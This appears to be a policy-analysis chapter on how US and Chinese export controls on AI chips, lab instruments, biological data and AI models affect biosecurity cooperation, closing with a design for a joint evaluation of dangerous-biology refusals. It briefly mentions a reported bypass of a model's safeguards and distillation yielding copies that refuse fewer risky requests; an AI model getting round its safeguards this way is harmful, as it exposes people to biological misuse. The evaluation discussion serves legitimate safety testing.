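Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or knowledge to named countries or users. The experts who signed the joint statement of February 2026 could leave them out, but their governments argue about them constantly. The United States restricts China's access to AI chips and laboratory instruments, and for a few weeks in 2026 it also restricted foreign access to some American AI models. China restricts exports of minerals and human genetic data. The two governments also accuse each other of concealing dangerous biological work. These disputes may prevent cooperation on biosecurity or only make it more awkward.

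### AI chips

The United States has limited exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to slow Chinese military uses of AI. President Trump relaxed the limits in December 2025 by agreeing to sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must also prevent banned users from renting the chips remotely. None of these conditions requires a buyer to test its models for biological risk.

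The trade that followed was erratic. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held off after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips. It also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The American tests take place during that stop, so they may add to Beijing's suspicion even if they reassure Washington.

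Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China.

On 16 November the Commerce Department also limited chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to the same computing power. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

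### Laboratory instruments, suppliers and data

Some American export controls explicitly connect AI with biology. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted machines that measure many features of individual cells at once and machines that analyse whole proteins. Its rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), explains that these instruments produce large, high-quality biological datasets, which countries of concern could use to train AI for military purposes such as human performance enhancement, links between brains and machines, new materials "and possibly biological weapons".

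Exporters need a licence for most destinations, and the bureau refuses applications for China and Russia by default. The rule exempts many authorised medical devices, and the bureau expected it to add about 1,170 licences a year. Biological weapons come last in the list of examples, and with a qualification, so military competition in general seems to have motivated the rule more than biosecurity did. The rule is also a poor defence against terrorists, who are unlikely to collect the data for a new AI model when they can download an existing one.

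The BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, concerns purchases rather than exports. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), federal agencies may not contract with a company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract. The law also restricts grants. It covers services for storing and transmitting biological data as well as equipment, according to another law firm, Sidley (2025).

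The White House budget office must publish its first list of these companies by 18 December 2026. It then has 180 days to issue guidance, after which regulators have a year to change the contracting rules, which will take effect 60 to 90 days later, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). If each step takes the full time allowed, the contracting ban will take effect in late summer 2028.

One category of listed companies will come from the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies (Goodwin, 2025). The January 2025 register included BGI Genomics, which belongs to the same group as BGI Bio-Solutions, one of the Chinese synthesis companies that have promised to screen orders. A Chinese company could therefore lose American customers under the law, however well it screens. A supplier that expects to lose the American market anyway has less reason to meet American standards. Congress could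 reduce this problem by letting suppliers' certificates count in decisions about exemptions, though lawmakers worried about Chinese military links would probably resist.

Both countries also restrict biological data. Since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has barred most transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. That month the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped institutions in those countries from using its controlled-access databases. China's 2023 rules required a security review before anyone shared genome sequences from more than 500 people with foreigners, and its November 2026 rules still require approval for international projects that use Chinese genetic material.

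These rules mainly protect information about people. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 were more worried about data that would help a model learn what makes a pathogen dangerous. Rules on human genomes do little to keep that data from terrorists. The United States and China could therefore agree on access to pathogen data without giving up their restrictions on human data. But officials who have spent years treating biological data as a national asset may find the distinction hard to accept.

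### The Australia Group

Countries that export biological equipment coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. The group maintains common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, including some machines that make DNA, and each member requires licences to export the listed items. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, and consult before approving one that another member has refused. The group has no treaty and cannot punish a member.

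States outside the group object that mostly rich countries decide what the rest may buy. They have no vote on the lists, and a refused buyer may never learn whether the exporter suspected a weapons programme or wanted to hold back a competitor. Many regard such refusals as a breach of Article X and raise the complaint repeatedly in the Geneva talks. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution calling for fewer restrictions on peaceful trade. The group's members reply that they refuse few sales and that Article III obliges them not to help anyone acquire biological weapons.

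Some critics of the Australia Group accept export controls in principle. China adopted its own controls in 2002 on many of the biological agents and equipment that the group covers. India joined the group in 2018 after decades outside it. The dispute is largely about who draws up the lists, which suggests that controls on biological AI tools would meet less resistance if countries such as China, Brazil and South Africa helped write them.

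The group's current rules would not cover most of those tools anyway. They generally exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, so they probably do not apply to a university that publishes a design model and its weights. To control such a model, a member would have to restrict publication itself, which many scientists at its own universities would oppose.

### Disputes over AI models

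American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but most leading American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April President Trump's science adviser alleged that entities based mainly in China were copying American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge.

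The accusations matter for biosecurity because, as Anthropic argues, a copy may acquire some of a model's abilities without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's results are consistent with this argument, since DeepSeek and Moonshot models refused far fewer risky requests than Anthropic's did. But French models that nobody has accused of being copies also refused few requests, so developers' own choices can explain the pattern. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the Chinese models improved, and outsiders cannot check that number because Anthropic's records are private.

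On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A partner company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government was worried chiefly about cyberattacks. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon and reports Anthropic's reply that other public models had similar weaknesses. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards for future models.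 The article adds that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all.

The order did not distinguish between rivals and allies, so it would have applied to a British government tester as well as a Chinese one. It also came by private letter and took effect immediately. A foreign laboratory planning a joint study must now allow for losing access to an American model overnight.

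### Accusations about biology

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has damaged trust more than any export control on biology. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or from research in Wuhan, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The CIA came to favor the research explanation in January 2025. Three months later, the White House published a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. China's government replied the same month with a white paper suggesting the virus might have appeared first in the United States.

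An expert group advising the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to animals as the source of COVID-19, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied genetic sequences from many early patients or information the group requested about work in Wuhan's laboratories. Other governments had also not shared the intelligence reports the group requested.

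China's refusal is consistent with a leak, but also with the government expecting foreigners to use any disclosure against it. Either explanation is bad for an AI incident channel. A government that has seen an unexplained outbreak lead to years of accusations will hesitate to report the next one early, even if it has nothing to hide. The two governments may never agree about Wuhan, but they could agree on which samples and records a country should share in the first weeks of a future outbreak.

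The United States also publishes yearly judgements on whether other countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2024 the State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Its findings on China were weaker. It had concerns about dual-use research at Chinese military medical institutions, and could not establish that China had eliminated the weapons programme that American officials believe it once had. It also raised concerns about Iran. Doubt about whether China has eliminated a programme is much less serious than a conclusion that Russia has one, though news reports sometimes treat all four countries alike.

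Russia and China deny the American findings. Russia points to its own accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, while China says it has never had biological weapons and demands that the United States explain its own military research. Chinese officials also point out that the verification protocol Washington rejected might have tested such claims. This is a fair criticism of American policy, but it is not evidence that China complies. The public American reports include little of the underlying evidence because disclosing it could expose sources. Foreign governments therefore have to judge the reports largely by how much they trust the United States.

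### Whether controls remove China's reason to cooperate

One argument against American export controls is that they give China no reason to cooperate. If Washington treats Chinese progress in AI as a threat, Beijing may see any proposed safeguard as another attempt to hold it back, and may refuse even those that would protect its own people. If the argument were right, we would expect talks to stop or shrink after new controls. The table lists four occasions when the United States tightened its chip policy.

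| American action | What happened next |
|---|---|
| **October 2023:** tighter limits on AI chips | The two presidents set up consultations on AI the following month |
| **December 2024:** wider controls on chips and the equipment to make them | China banned exports of three minerals to the United States; both countries renewed their science agreement ten days later |
| **Around June 2026:** measures against what the Commerce Department called loopholes | China protested; the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and incident channel in September |
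| **November 2026:** limits on remote access to chips | China threatened countermeasures; Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after the announcement |

Export controls evidently do not make talks on AI impossible, since China objected every time but did not break them off. It retaliated in 2024 through trade, by banning mineral exports to the United States. It has since suspended that ban, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until late January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The extension came eight days after the new chip rules.

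The record cannot show that controls do no harm, because nobody knows what China would have offered without them, and a government can attend meetings while refusing anything demanding. China also had unrelated reasons for restraint. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Chinese commerce ministry researcher Zhou Mi says Beijing is waiting to see what Washington decides and could still act. According to the same article, Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027. China may respond differently if enforcement of the November rules badly hurts Chinese companies.

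The argument is weak, even in theory, for narrow biosecurity measures. A Chinese screening law would protect people in China from terrorists whether or not Chinese companies can buy American chips. The argument is more persuasive for limits on publishing model weights, which would burden Chinese developers more than American ones.

### Whether controls protect anyone or provide leverage

Supporters of controls could reply that slowing China's AI industry is itself a biosecurity measure, because it delays the day when anyone can download a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon. The length of the delay depends on how much computing power the controls remove. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.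 On that estimate, perfect enforcement of the present rules would remove about 40 per cent.

Suppose that better methods reduce the computing needed to build a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. A developer with only 60 per cent of its former computing power would have to wait until the requirement had also fallen to 60 per cent, which takes

ln(0.6) / ln(1/3) ≈ 0.46 years,

or between five and six months. The rate of improvement is an assumption, enforcement will not be perfect, and companies might protect their largest training runs by cutting other work. A delay of a few months would still be useful if governments spent the time on defences such as compulsory screening. For many biological AI tools, which need much less computing power, chip controls would cause little delay.

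The claim that controls provide leverage assumes that Washington could ease them in return for Chinese safeguards. So far it has used them to obtain other things. The H200 licences came with a 25 per cent duty and protection for American chip supplies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) defended the sales as good for the "American technology ecosystem". China's own limits on H200 imports suggest that Beijing also valued the offer less than American officials might have assumed. Access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be worth more, but according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested selling them only in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

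The clearest case of an export control producing a safety commitment involved an American company, Anthropic. Within 18 days of losing its right to serve foreign users, it promised to work on standards. Washington has much more power over a company under its own jurisdiction than over China, which can retaliate with its own controls. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and The Straits Times credits Chinese mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

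The two governments do not appear to have tried a bargain, so these obstacles do not prove that one would fail. They could test the idea by linking one modest American concession to one Chinese measure that outsiders can observe. For example, the United States could exempt screened suppliers from parts of BIOSECURE once China makes screening compulsory. However, China might then delay measures it would have adopted anyway, in the hope of winning concessions for them.

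### Whether rivalry and safety talks can coexist

A third view is that governments can compete in one set of meetings and cooperate in another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked together to eradicate smallpox. The events of November 2026 offer some support for this view. Zhou observed that different American agencies have "different practices", which suggests that some people in Beijing do not see all American measures as a single policy.

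The present channels for discussing AI are not very separate from trade negotiations. Bessent, who leads the American side on AI, also negotiates on trade. Both subjects depend heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. Talks that rely on the two leaders' support could end if either changes his mind or leaves office.

Earlier cases are mixed. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which were unrelated to the talks. In December 2024 the two governments extended their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. They preserved the agreement by dropping the areas where their rivalry was strongest, which probably include AI applied to biology.

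Technical bodies such as ISO are more likely to stay out of political disputes, since few politicians would gain attention by cancelling their work. Health agencies would also be suitable partners, but the dispute over COVID-19 and American limits on research funding have made contact between them politically risky. A biosecurity channel would therefore be safest if it had a narrow technical task and was run by officials who have no part in trade negotiations.

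### A joint model test that avoids the controls

An American and a Chinese institute might want to compare how readily models from both countries answer dangerous biological questions, and how much the models help beginners with laboratory work. The simplest plan would be to put all the models, questions and researchers in one place, but almost every restriction described above would obstruct it.

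| Part of the test | Obstacle | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed American models** | The government may again require a licence for foreign users; Anthropic also refuses to serve companies under Chinese control | Each institute tests its own country's closed models |
| **Open-weight models** | Few, since the weights are already public | Both institutes test the same downloaded copy |
| **Computers** | A data centre in a third country may lose access to advanced chips if it serves Chinese companies | Each institute uses its own computers |
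| **Dangerous questions** | They could spread harmful knowledge or reveal what a government fears | Each institute writes its own and keeps them secret |
| **Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities** | They are commercially valuable and could help a rival | The institutes agree on a basic published method |
| **Laboratory work** | Controls on pathogens and instruments | Harmless beginners' exercises with ordinary equipment |
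| **Data on participants** | Privacy and genetic data rules | No genetic data; the institutes exchange only averages |

American export controls can apply even to conversations. Someone who shares controlled technical knowledge with a foreign national in Boston has legally exported it to that person's country. Published information is mostly exempt, so the institutes should publish their method first and discuss only what it contains. They should also get written advice from the Commerce Department before they talk. The Chinese institute would probably need its own government's approval.

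If the institutes use different secret questions, they need to check whether one set is harder, which they can do with the shared open-weight model. Suppose each institute asks it 400 questions, and it refuses 35 per cent of the American questions and 50 per cent of the Chinese ones. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would mean the two tests differ. The institutes could then compare their descriptions of the question categories and adjust the tests before using them on other models.

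The laboratory part could follow the same pattern. Each institute would recruit beginners in its own country, give half of them a domestic model, and measure how much better that half did at a safe exercise than the other half. Differences in schooling and language would make the two countries' results hard to compare directly, so both institutes should add a group that uses the shared model. The extra group would require more participants than the Boston trial, which was already too small to measure modest effects precisely.

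The design's drawbacks are that each government would have to trust the other institute's report on its closed models, and that neither would learn anything about unreleased systems. An institute could lie about a closed model, but its partner could expose a false report on the shared one by asking for a few retired questions and running them on its own copy.
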